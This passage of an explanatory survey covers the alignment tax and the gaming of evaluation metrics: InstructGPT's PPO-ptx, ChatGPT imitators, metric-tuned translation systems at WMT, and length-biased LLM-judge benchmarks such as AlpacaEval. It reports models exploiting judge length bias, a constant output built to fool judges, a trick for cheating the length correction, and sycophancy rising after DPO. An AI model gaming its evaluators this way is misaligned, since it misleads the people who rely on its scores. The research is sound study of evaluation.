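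In InstructGPT, the largest model trained with PPO lost the most on SQuADv2, DROP and translation, so the encouraging trend with size seen in prompting did not hold for reinforcement learning.

### Mixing pretraining back in

The team's remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a second term to the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

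The first term is the reward minus the KL penalty, as before. In the second, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and $\log\pi_\theta(z)$ is higher when the policy predicts that passage better. The constant $\gamma$ is the weight on this term, and setting it to zero gives ordinary PPO. At each step the team added the gradients of the two terms, using eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes.

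With worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Without worked examples, it scored 15.2 on DROP, barely above PPO and far below GPT-3's 27.5. HellaSwag and translation are the fairer tests of PPO-ptx, because the team chose $\gamma$ = 27.8 for all model sizes after testing values on SQuADv2 and DROP with the 1.3B model.

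On the 1.3B model, raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, did not reverse the benchmark declines, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, which are far less varied than pretraining text, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts seldom require.

Adding the pretraining term to PPO (PPO-ptx) recovered reading comprehension but reduced truthfulness. At 1.3B, PPO raised the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 19% to 52%, but PPO-ptx reached only 29%. At 175B, the share was 75% with PPO and 69% with PPO-ptx. Labellers' preferences hardly changed when the team added the term, so the win rate reflected neither effect.

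The results suggest that people whose requests resembled those of OpenAI's customers would usually be happier with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. People who needed translations, or short answers extracted from documents, would have had good reason to hesitate before choosing it. Rater preference and the academic benchmarks cover different uses, so neither result is evidence against the other.

### The models that imitated ChatGPT

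A year later, a similar pattern appeared in open models fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT's answers, but this time the raters missed something they were supposed to judge. Several teams announced that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, and one claimed that its model, Vicuna, reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using conversations that people had shared online. They used no preference data and trained the models only to predict ChatGPT's words. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

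On benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Natural Questions, which asks about facts found in Wikipedia, shows the contrast most clearly:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 17 | 20 |
| Shared ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

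ChatGPT itself scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation works for a narrow task but doesn't transfer ChatGPT's knowledge more broadly.

The decline on Natural Questions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark requires an exact match with the reference answer and a model trained on chat may give the right name inside a sentence. The factual questions used in training had answers of just a few words, so the model learned the format from them as well as the facts. The lack of improvement on the other benchmarks is more convincing, because they include multiple-choice questions and programming tasks graded by tests.

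The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%, close to the 83% for a second ChatGPT answer. GPT-4 judged 98% of that imitator's answers authoritative in tone, up from 57%. In one example, the imitator explains a machine learning method using ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list and a summary, but the explanation is completely wrong. Crowdworkers without expertise or much time can easily miss that. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowdworkers'.

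These ratings support the claim that the imitators' answers appeal to non-experts about as much as ChatGPT's do, but not the claim of near parity, because correctness is part of answer quality and the benchmarks showed a large gap in it. The ratings therefore overstated the imitators' progress. InstructGPT's benchmarks mostly tested things customers rarely asked for, so the disagreement there exposed a side effect. Asking whether a benchmark tests something the raters should have considered helps distinguish such cases.

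### Does preference tuning still cost ability?

Some open developers now publish benchmark scores after each stage of training, which makes an alignment tax easier to find. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for models with 7B and 32B parameters. Training consists of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from checks such as whether a maths answer is right. The paper reports gains at every stage for the Think models, which reason step by step before answering.

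That is a real change from InstructGPT, though a gain at every stage doesn't necessarily mean a gain on every benchmark. Most of InstructGPT's loss on DROP also seems to have occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, so a comparison that starts after that stage would miss a similar loss.

The preference data may explain part of the improvement. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that about 27,000 of the roughly 150,000 preference pairs in the Olmo 3 data are maths problems, and about 42,000 more test precise instruction following. Preference tuning therefore trains some of the skills that the benchmarks measure.

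The alignment tax persists elsewhere, and *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, still describes it as "widely observed". Maths scores can fall sharply. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), raising a setting that controls the strength of alignment from 0 to 2 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 82.2 to 65.5. Its general knowledge score fell by only 2 points, and its TruthfulQA score rose by almost 5. The paper describes the decrease in reasoning ability as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of about 17 points on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B lost only about 2 points on the same problems.

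*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found an even wider spread within one model after DPO. Averaged over eight runs, scores changed by −0.55 points on information extraction (too small to detect), −3.52 on producing JSON (a structured data format), and −30.16 on a routing task. The losses were larger on tasks whose format was less like that of the preference data. Missing coverage alone can't explain them, because the preference data didn't directly cover extraction either. The training signal didn't reveal these losses, since the model separated winning from losing answers almost as well on held-out pairs as on the training pairs.

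Tuning a model directly for a skill doesn't guarantee that the skill improves. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) applied preference tuning for correct code to models that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Results got worse in 47.4% of cases, stayed flat in 36.8% and improved in 15.8%. Those percentages would fit as few as 19 cases, so the exact split isn't very reliable, but most cases clearly didn't improve.

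Researchers are still looking for remedies that need fewer resources than mixing in pretraining text. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, selects preference pairs to balance the gain in alignment against the loss of existing abilities.

Even a model that improves on ability benchmarks can get worse in ways those benchmarks don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested how often the 7B Olmo 3 model sycophantically agrees with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed.

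## Translation systems tuned on the metrics that rank them

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on one kind of evidence and tested it on several others, so disagreements were easy to find. Developers of translation systems often use the same metric, or a closely related one, both to build a system and to show that it is good. The training and reported scores then tend to agree, and any problem may only become visible when people read the translations.

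### Learned metrics and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation researchers long relied on BLEU and on chrF, which counts shared runs of characters instead of words. Both have repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgement, so most researchers now also use learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict the score a person would give a translation. COMET uses the source text, the translation and a human reference, while BLEURT compares the translation with the reference alone. MetricX predicts an error score from 0 to 25, so lower is better. Some learned metrics need no reference, so they can score translations of texts without a human translation. Researchers call this quality estimation and often use CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, for it.

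A neural metric that predicts human scores is much like a reward model, and developers use it like one. They can score a large pool of translated sentences with it and train on the best. They can use it in preference tuning, either as the reward in reinforcement learning or to pick the winner and loser of each pair for a loss such as DPO's. Or they can leave the translation model unchanged and use the metric to choose among its translations.

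The usual way to choose is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. A new text has no human reference, so MBR uses the model's other candidates as stand-ins. It scores each candidate against every other one and keeps the candidate with the highest average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y\in C}\; \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{y'\in C,\; y'\neq y} m(x,y,y')$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidates, $x$ is the source text, and $m(x,y,y')$ is the metric's score for $y$ with $y'$ as the reference. In decision theory, "risk" means expected loss, and the candidate with the highest expected score has the lowest risk.

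Suppose the source is the German sentence "Der Zug fällt heute aus". It means that the train is cancelled today, but the verb literally translates as "falls out". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the metric be the F1 score for shared words.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The train is cancelled today" | – | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| B: "The train was cancelled today" | 0.80 | – | 0.55 | 0.67 |
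| C: "The train is falling out today" | 0.73 | 0.55 | – | 0.64 |

A is the correct translation, but it wins because it is the most typical candidate, and this metric never compares it with the German. If B had been "The train falls out today", C would have won with 0.73, against 0.66 for each of the others. COMET does use the source text, which should help, but it can still give a high score to an error that several candidates share.

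### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem formally. An evaluation normally computes $m(x, h(x), r)$, where $h(x)$ is the system's translation of $x$ and $r$ is the reference. Metric interference occurs when $h(x)$ depends on $m$, or on another metric that shares errors with $m$. The interference is direct if the system uses a metric to choose among outputs at test time, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect if the metric affects the model's weights, through filtered data or preference tuning. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more, and their experiments with filtering and MBR supported this. They did not test preference tuning.

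The filtering experiment trained small Gemma models, each on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three quality-estimation metrics. On English–Chinese translation, nearly every metric scored the filtered models higher than the random one, including BLEU, which rose from 21.70 to 26.16 with CometKiwi filtering. So filtering probably helps. The best filter is much harder to identify, because each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected.

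The MBR experiment used Tower-v2-7B, a strong translation model, with 20 candidates per text. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. These are the English–Chinese results:

| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
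| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

A COMET gain of more than one point normally means that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think the rate is lower here because the system used COMET to choose its translations. The lower chrF and BLEU scores don't prove that the translations got worse, though. Word overlap can fall while quality rises, as it did with the Reddit summaries, and Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that overlap metrics may be biased against this kind of system.

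To separate interference from ordinary improvement, they compared the change in COMET with the change in chrF for each text. Replacing the 7B model with a 70B one, without using a metric to choose the output, moved COMET and chrF in the same direction on more than 70% of texts. Adding MBR with COMET to the 7B model moved them in the same direction on about 63% of texts, but on roughly 33% COMET rose while chrF fell. A minority of texts therefore accounts for the difference in how the averages moved. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

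Researchers who know about this problem often tune on one learned metric and report another, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. When BLEURT chose the translations, COMET scores were also too high relative to chrF, though by less. The two metrics correlate at 0.75 on individual texts, probably because they were trained on similar data. As the earlier arithmetic of shared errors shows, a related metric can then appear to confirm a gain.

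Language-model judges had the same problem. Pombal and colleagues ran MBR on Chinese–English with two of them, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. MBR with Prometheus raised the Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 on a five-point scale, but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. The InstructScore result for the same translations improved slightly, so a paper that reported only the two judges would have shown only gains.

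Human ratings from the 2024 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) suggest that much of the distortion comes from errors in COMET, not just from a quirk of chrF. A 70B version of Tower-v2 that used MBR with COMET came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair, but not in the human ranking. On English–Chinese, its COMET scores were also inflated relative to its human scores, compared with GPT-4's.

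### MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It estimates what COMET score a translation would have received if COMET had not helped to choose it:

1. Take translations from a system that used no metric, and score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. They used a random forest, which averages many small decision trees.
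3. Score the suspect system's translations with the other metrics only, and use the model's prediction in place of the real COMET score.

If a translation has an unusually high COMET score but mediocre scores on the other metrics, the prediction will be lower than its COMET score. The method needs no human ratings, but it requires knowing which metric interfered. The other metrics are also somewhat distorted, and Pombal and colleagues hope that using several reduces the distortion.

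MintAdjust was tested on comparisons between Tower and the other 2024 systems in 11 language pairs. The measure was soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 when metric scores and human ratings give the same confidence that one system is better than another. Over all comparisons, COMET and MintAdjust scored almost the same, at 0.8277 and 0.8278. In comparisons with the strongest rivals, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678. The best other single metric scored 0.652, so replacing COMET with another single metric would have lowered accuracy.

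A version of MintAdjust that used only reference-based metrics and learned from more systems reached 0.866 over all comparisons. Pombal and colleagues found it by trying many variants on the same test, so this apparently large improvement needs confirming on new data. For now the correction seems sensible but small, and it doesn't replace human ratings.

### The 2025 competition

Every year, WMT invites teams to translate texts they haven't seen before. In 2025, 36 teams entered and the organisers added 24 other systems, including general chat models. That was too many for people to rate in full, so the organisers first built an automatic ranking, AutoRank, from five metrics. Two were language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, both using a grading prompt called GEMBA. The others were MetricX and two relatives of COMET, CometKiwi and xCOMET.

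For each metric, AutoRank subtracts the median system's score and divides by the difference between the best score and the 25th-percentile score, so that a few terrible systems don't shrink the differences among the good ones. It then averages the five results and rescales them from 1 for the best system to the number of systems for the worst. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody knows how reliable the learned metrics are, it uses only a variant of chrF.

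*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its ranking might favour systems that use MBR or quality estimation to choose their output. Eleven teams reported using MBR. The organisers had included language-model judges partly to reduce this bias, but some entrants had used one of those judges, GEMBA, as a reward model. The organisers had also supplied CometKiwi scores for the recommended training data to help teams filter it.

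The organisers also used AutoRank to help choose which systems people would rate. They took the eight best small open systems and then the best of the rest, up to about 18 per language pair. A good system that scored badly on the metrics could therefore be left out of the human evaluation.

The official results come from *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). In most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. The table compares each system's position in AutoRank with its official human rank. The human rank is a range when annotators couldn't separate a system from its neighbours. The human ranking also includes a professional translation, which can push a system down by one place.

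| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Algharb | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 → 1–3 | 6 → 5–12 | 2 → 1–3 |
| Czech | 1 → 2 | 9 → 10–14 | 2 → 1 |
| Chinese | 1 → 2–4 | 4 → 1 | 2–3 → 6–11 |
| Ukrainian | 1 → 4–5 | 6 → 1–3 | 2 → 1–3 |
| Estonian | 1 → 5–6 | 6 → 5–6 | 2 → 2 |
| Japanese | 1 → 8–12 | 7 → 2–6 | 3 → 2–4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 → 11–16 | 3 → 11–16 | 8 → 4 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT is a 7B model trained with GRPO on scores from a larger xCOMET and from GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. Three of AutoRank's five metrics were closely related to these training metrics. The model came first in AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated, but the human raters put it in a tie for first in only two, Korean and Italian. Kocmi and colleagues think its training signal may explain the gap between the two rankings.

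Some decline was likely because a system in first place can't rise, but Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead in AutoRank was often large. In Russian it scored 1.0 and the next system 4.2 (lower is better), yet raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 80.2 and Gemini 83.4. Its automatic scores clearly overstated its quality. It was still the best of the small open systems overall, and raters often placed it above much larger models.

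Not all metric-tuned systems ranked lower with human raters than with AutoRank. Algharb's developers used preference tuning, MBR and quality estimation, and raters placed it higher than AutoRank did in Chinese, Ukrainian and Japanese. The Chinese and Japanese results are the least certain, because the correlation between annotators was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, compared with 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Human rankings can also be coarse. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that WMT's own ratings separated eight systems into two groups, while a more detailed procedure separated them into seven.

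The most striking failure was in Egyptian Arabic, where many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Quality-estimation metrics usually have no input that specifies the target language, so they can easily miss this error. The GPT-4.1 judge did much better, perhaps because the GEMBA prompt names the target language. Its five highest-scoring systems were the same five that raters scored highest. But AutoRank averaged the judge's scores with those of four other metrics, which obscured its best evidence.

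### Do people like what the metrics choose?

The results also include both Command A, a chat model, and CommandA-WMT, a version its developers adapted for the competition with preference tuning and MBR. People rated both models in seven language pairs where AutoRank used its learned metrics. A lower AutoRank is better. The Korean human scores count errors, so closer to zero is better.

| Language pair | AutoRank: original | AutoRank: adapted | Human score: original | Human score: adapted |
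|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all seven. Human raters clearly preferred the adapted version in the first three and the original in the last two, and the official rank ranges overlap for Italian and Korean. An improvement in AutoRank was therefore a poor predictor of human preference. The adapted version also used extra training data and reasoning, so the metrics may not be the only cause of these gains and losses.

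There is still a good case for tuning on metrics, because doing so can improve a system even when the metric overstates the improvement. Pombal and colleagues cite four studies in which people consistently preferred the results of metric-guided decoding, such as MBR, to those of ordinary decoding. In preference tuning, *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues, 2025) replaced human choices with a quality-estimation model in a variant of DPO, and human evaluation confirmed the gains.

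### The 2026 competition

WMT (2026) announced that it would no longer publish a preliminary automatic ranking, starting with the 2026 evaluation, and that people would rate every system except obviously broken ones. AutoRank therefore no longer influences which systems people rate. There is also no official automatic ranking to compare with the human one, but two participating teams provide partial comparisons.

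*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the systems with a language-model judge. Machine output that people had corrected ranked best, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The paper suggests that the judge either rewards polish or penalises translations that depart from the structure of the source, and leaves the choice between these explanations to the human evaluation. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) analysed the released ratings from that evaluation in *In the Blind* and found that translation from scratch came first, which fits the second explanation better.

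The corrected machine translations came second or eighth, depending on whether one averages the ratings by document or by segment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and four competition entries (TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT) were the strongest machine systems. UvA-MT's result also supports metric-based selection, since *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes using language-model judges to compare candidate translations in pairs.

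Kanojia and colleagues also, in effect, ran a large test of selection by metric. To make references for languages that had no human ones, they used seven models to generate up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents, then selected among them with quality-estimation metrics. An early version picked 154 documents that appeared to be in the wrong language, though nine of these were correct Indonesian that the language detector mistook for Malay. Of 198 translations into Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. An MBR-style comparison among the top three candidates still left 87 documents in the wrong language, because several candidates in the same wrong language raise one another's scores, as the two "falling out" translations did above.

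The final selection method penalised output in the wrong language and otherwise relied on MetricX, which had tracked human rankings best in the 2025 data. This removed the wrong-language documents, but the method still selected poor translations. MetricX gave TranslateGemma, a specialised translation model, the lowest average predicted error of any model, at 4.63 against 5.06 for GPT-5.5 and 5.11 for Gemini. People gave the translations selected from TranslateGemma an average score of 54.1, against 79.0 for those from GPT-5.5 and 80.9 for those from Gemini.

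These averages cover different documents, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap. Gemini's own competition entry scored 82.5 on the documents where the selector had picked a specialised or smaller open model, almost the same as the 82.8 it scored where the selector had picked GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Kanojia and colleagues note that some of the seven models may have been tuned on metrics related to those used for selection. They don't show that this happened with TranslateGemma, and MetricX's scores for it might simply be inaccurate.

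The finished references were still good enough for ranking whole systems. On texts that also had a human translation, chrF scores against the machine-made references had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ranking, compared with 0.82 for scores against the human translations. The exception was GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the references. It had the highest chrF score but came eighth in the human ranking.

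## Chat models ranked by automatic judges that favour length and style

Most researchers who propose new ways of tuning chat models ask a strong language model to judge the answers, because they rarely have a large human evaluation to check their metrics against, as translation researchers do each year. Three such tests became standard in 2023 and 2024: AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Variants of DPO competed on them, and scores climbed quickly. Some of the gain came from longer answers, and several of the methods that gained most also made a model much worse at school maths.

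### How a judge's choices become a score

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 everyday instructions | Compares the answer with GPT-4 Turbo's | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard | 500, mostly technical | Compares the answer with an early GPT-4's | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 in eight categories | Grades the answer by itself | Average grade from 1 to 10 |

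In the current version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. For each of the 805 instructions, the judge gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model as good as the baseline scores 50%.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arena-Hard scores chat models. The judge, usually GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares two models' answers on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders, in case it tends to favour the first answer, so each model gets 1,000 verdicts. A Bradley–Terry model, the same kind used to turn human choices into rewards, converts these verdicts into a score.

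These tests suited people inventing variants of DPO. Each variant has its own loss, so comparing their losses doesn't show which model is better, and open-ended requests have no single right answer to check against. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes AlpacaEval as fast, cheap and replicable, and notes that it was validated against 20,000 human annotations. The main human alternative was Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, but collecting live votes on every experimental model is too expensive.

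Feuer and colleagues classified 19 papers on tuning methods and datasets by what each paper reported in its main text. Only one of the nine papers from 2022 and 2023 relied entirely on automatic judges, but seven of the ten from 2024 did. The 19 are the papers whose methods Feuer and colleagues discuss, so these counts are only a rough guide to the whole field.

### Longer answers win more often

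Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how much length matters by adding a sentence to the prompt that told models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to be detailed and 22.9% when told to be concise. Asking for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the 18.3% that Mixtral 8x7B achieved with its ordinary answers.

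AlpacaEval's developers had known that the test favoured longer answers. They built it to help develop a single model, Alpaca, and did not correct for length because the people in their data also preferred longer answers. The bias became a bigger problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard and other teams had a reason to exploit it.

Preference tuning can unintentionally lengthen answers. Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that much of the reward improvement from RLHF came from longer answers, and that training with length as the only reward reproduced much of the benefit. Park and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in DPO, which sums log ratios over every token, so long answers influence each update more than short ones. If the winning answers in the data also tend to be longer, the model learns to write more. Their variant, R-DPO, adds a length correction to the loss.

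### Correcting for length

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression with a length term to the judge's verdicts, much as OpenAI's team had done with its labellers' choices between Reddit summaries. With the baseline fixed, it amounts to

$$P_m(x) = \sigma\Big(a_m + b_m \tanh\big(\Delta_x / s\big) + c_m h_x\Big)$$

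where $P_m(x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers model $m$'s answer to instruction $x$. The coefficient $a_m$ represents the model's general quality relative to the baseline. $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. $h_x$ represents how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and $b_m$ and $c_m$ say how strongly length and difficulty affect this model's results.

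After fitting the regression, Length-Controlled AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero and averages the resulting predictions over the 805 instructions. Suppose the model term $a_m$ is −0.4, the length coefficient $b_m$ is 0.8 and the difficulty term is zero. For an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the regression predicts a 55% chance of winning with the length term and 40% without it.

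The correction reduced the effect of the two prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. It also rearranged the leaderboard:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
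| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | down 8 |

The models in second, third and fourth place had all been open models that used PairRM, a small model that ranks answers, for tuning or for choosing among outputs. All three fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the idea that open models had exploited the length bias, though the rankings can't show whether anyone did so deliberately.

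Across 38 models, correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for that improvement is decent but not conclusive (p = 0.07). The stronger argument for the correction is that models gain much less from simply writing longer answers.

Like OpenAI's correction, the regression can overcorrect when answers are longer because they say more. It also created a new way to cheat: a developer could cut most answers to a few characters, leaving only good answers of about the baseline's length intact. The regression would then attribute the bad results to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. Penalising large values of $b_m$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still over three times the raw figure.

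Zheng and colleagues gave a more drastic demonstration in 2024 with a "model" that returned the same output for every prompt. The output answered none of the prompts, and they had designed it to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. It scored highly on all three benchmarks, including length-controlled AlpacaEval. This means that someone needs to look at the answers behind a leaderboard entry, but it doesn't discredit the scores of ordinary models, because ordinary preference tuning is unlikely to produce such a text.

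### SimPO's two sets of scores

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed one of the most successful variants of DPO. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log probability per token as the reward:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_l) - \mu\big)$$

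Here $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ is $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ divided by the number of tokens in $y$, and $\mu$ is a margin by which the winner's reward should exceed the loser's. Meng and colleagues chose this reward because it is close to the quantity that guides generation. DPO's reward can rank answers differently. Among the training pairs that a DPO-tuned model's own reward ranked correctly, the losing answer had the higher $\ell_\theta$ almost half the time.

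Dividing by length also discourages padding. Without that division, SimPO's answers on Mistral 7B grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters. The raw win rate still fell from 20.8% to 13.2%, because many of the answers were long and repetitive, and extra length doesn't help once the text becomes hard to read.

The training signal and the judge's scores diverged as Meng and colleagues raised the margin $\mu$. The model ranked held-out pairs more and more accurately, but its AlpacaEval score rose and then fell. They used AlpacaEval to show that ranking accuracy is an incomplete guide to the quality of what the model writes. Their results on ground-truth benchmarks give reason to doubt that AlpacaEval is a complete guide either.

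The table gives results for five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for chat. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and PairRM picked the best and the worst as a training pair. CPO is a variant that adds an imitation loss on the winning answers. GSM8K tests school maths, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Further tuning | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
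|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.3 | 6.9 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 51.7 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 28.8 | 7.0 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 54.0 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 32.6 | 7.0 | 49.8 | 66.9 | 59.0 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 33.1 | 7.0 | 43.9 | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 | 7.0 | 50.7 | 65.6 | 60.7 |

All nine methods that Meng and colleagues tested on this model raised its AlpacaEval score and lowered its GSM8K score. The methods that gained most on AlpacaEval tended to lose most on GSM8K, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between the two scores. The correlation is also negative in the paper's three other setups, though in one it is only −0.25. MT-Bench scores hardly changed, and Meng and colleagues consider the benchmark too small and noisy to separate the methods.

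SimPO had mixed effects on the model's benchmark results. TruthfulQA rose by nine points, and the average of six ground-truth benchmarks fell only from 66.9 to 65.3, even though maths fell by 18 points. The paper reports all of these results in an appendix and the judges' scores in the main text.

Meng and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including the training data and a mismatch in the test's prompt format. After they released their Llama models, users complained about weaker results on maths and general knowledge, so the researchers tested different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. These models trained on pairs chosen by a stronger reward model. Their GSM8K and MMLU scores can't be compared with those above because the test setup was different.

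| Learning rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 0.000001 (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The middle setting gained 18.6 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.5 in maths. Doubling the learning rate added another 9.1 points on AlpacaEval but lowered the maths score by 19.6. Most of the maths loss was therefore avoidable, but anyone choosing among these models by AlpacaEval would pick the one with the worst maths score.

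Meng and colleagues added an imitation loss on the winning answers, somewhat as OpenAI had mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training. GSM8K recovered from 55.7 to 64.1 in the original test setup, but AlpacaEval fell from 53.7 to 41.4.

The paper's argument that SimPO doesn't exploit length is also weaker than it looks. Meng and colleagues say its corrected win rate is consistently higher than its raw one, but in one of the four setups it is lower, at 32.1% against 34.8%. A corrected rate above the raw one also shows mainly that a model writes shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo, whose answers average about 2,050 characters. On Mistral 7B, SimPO doubled the length of the starting model's answers from 914 characters to 1,868, and they were still shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's.

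### What costs an answer points

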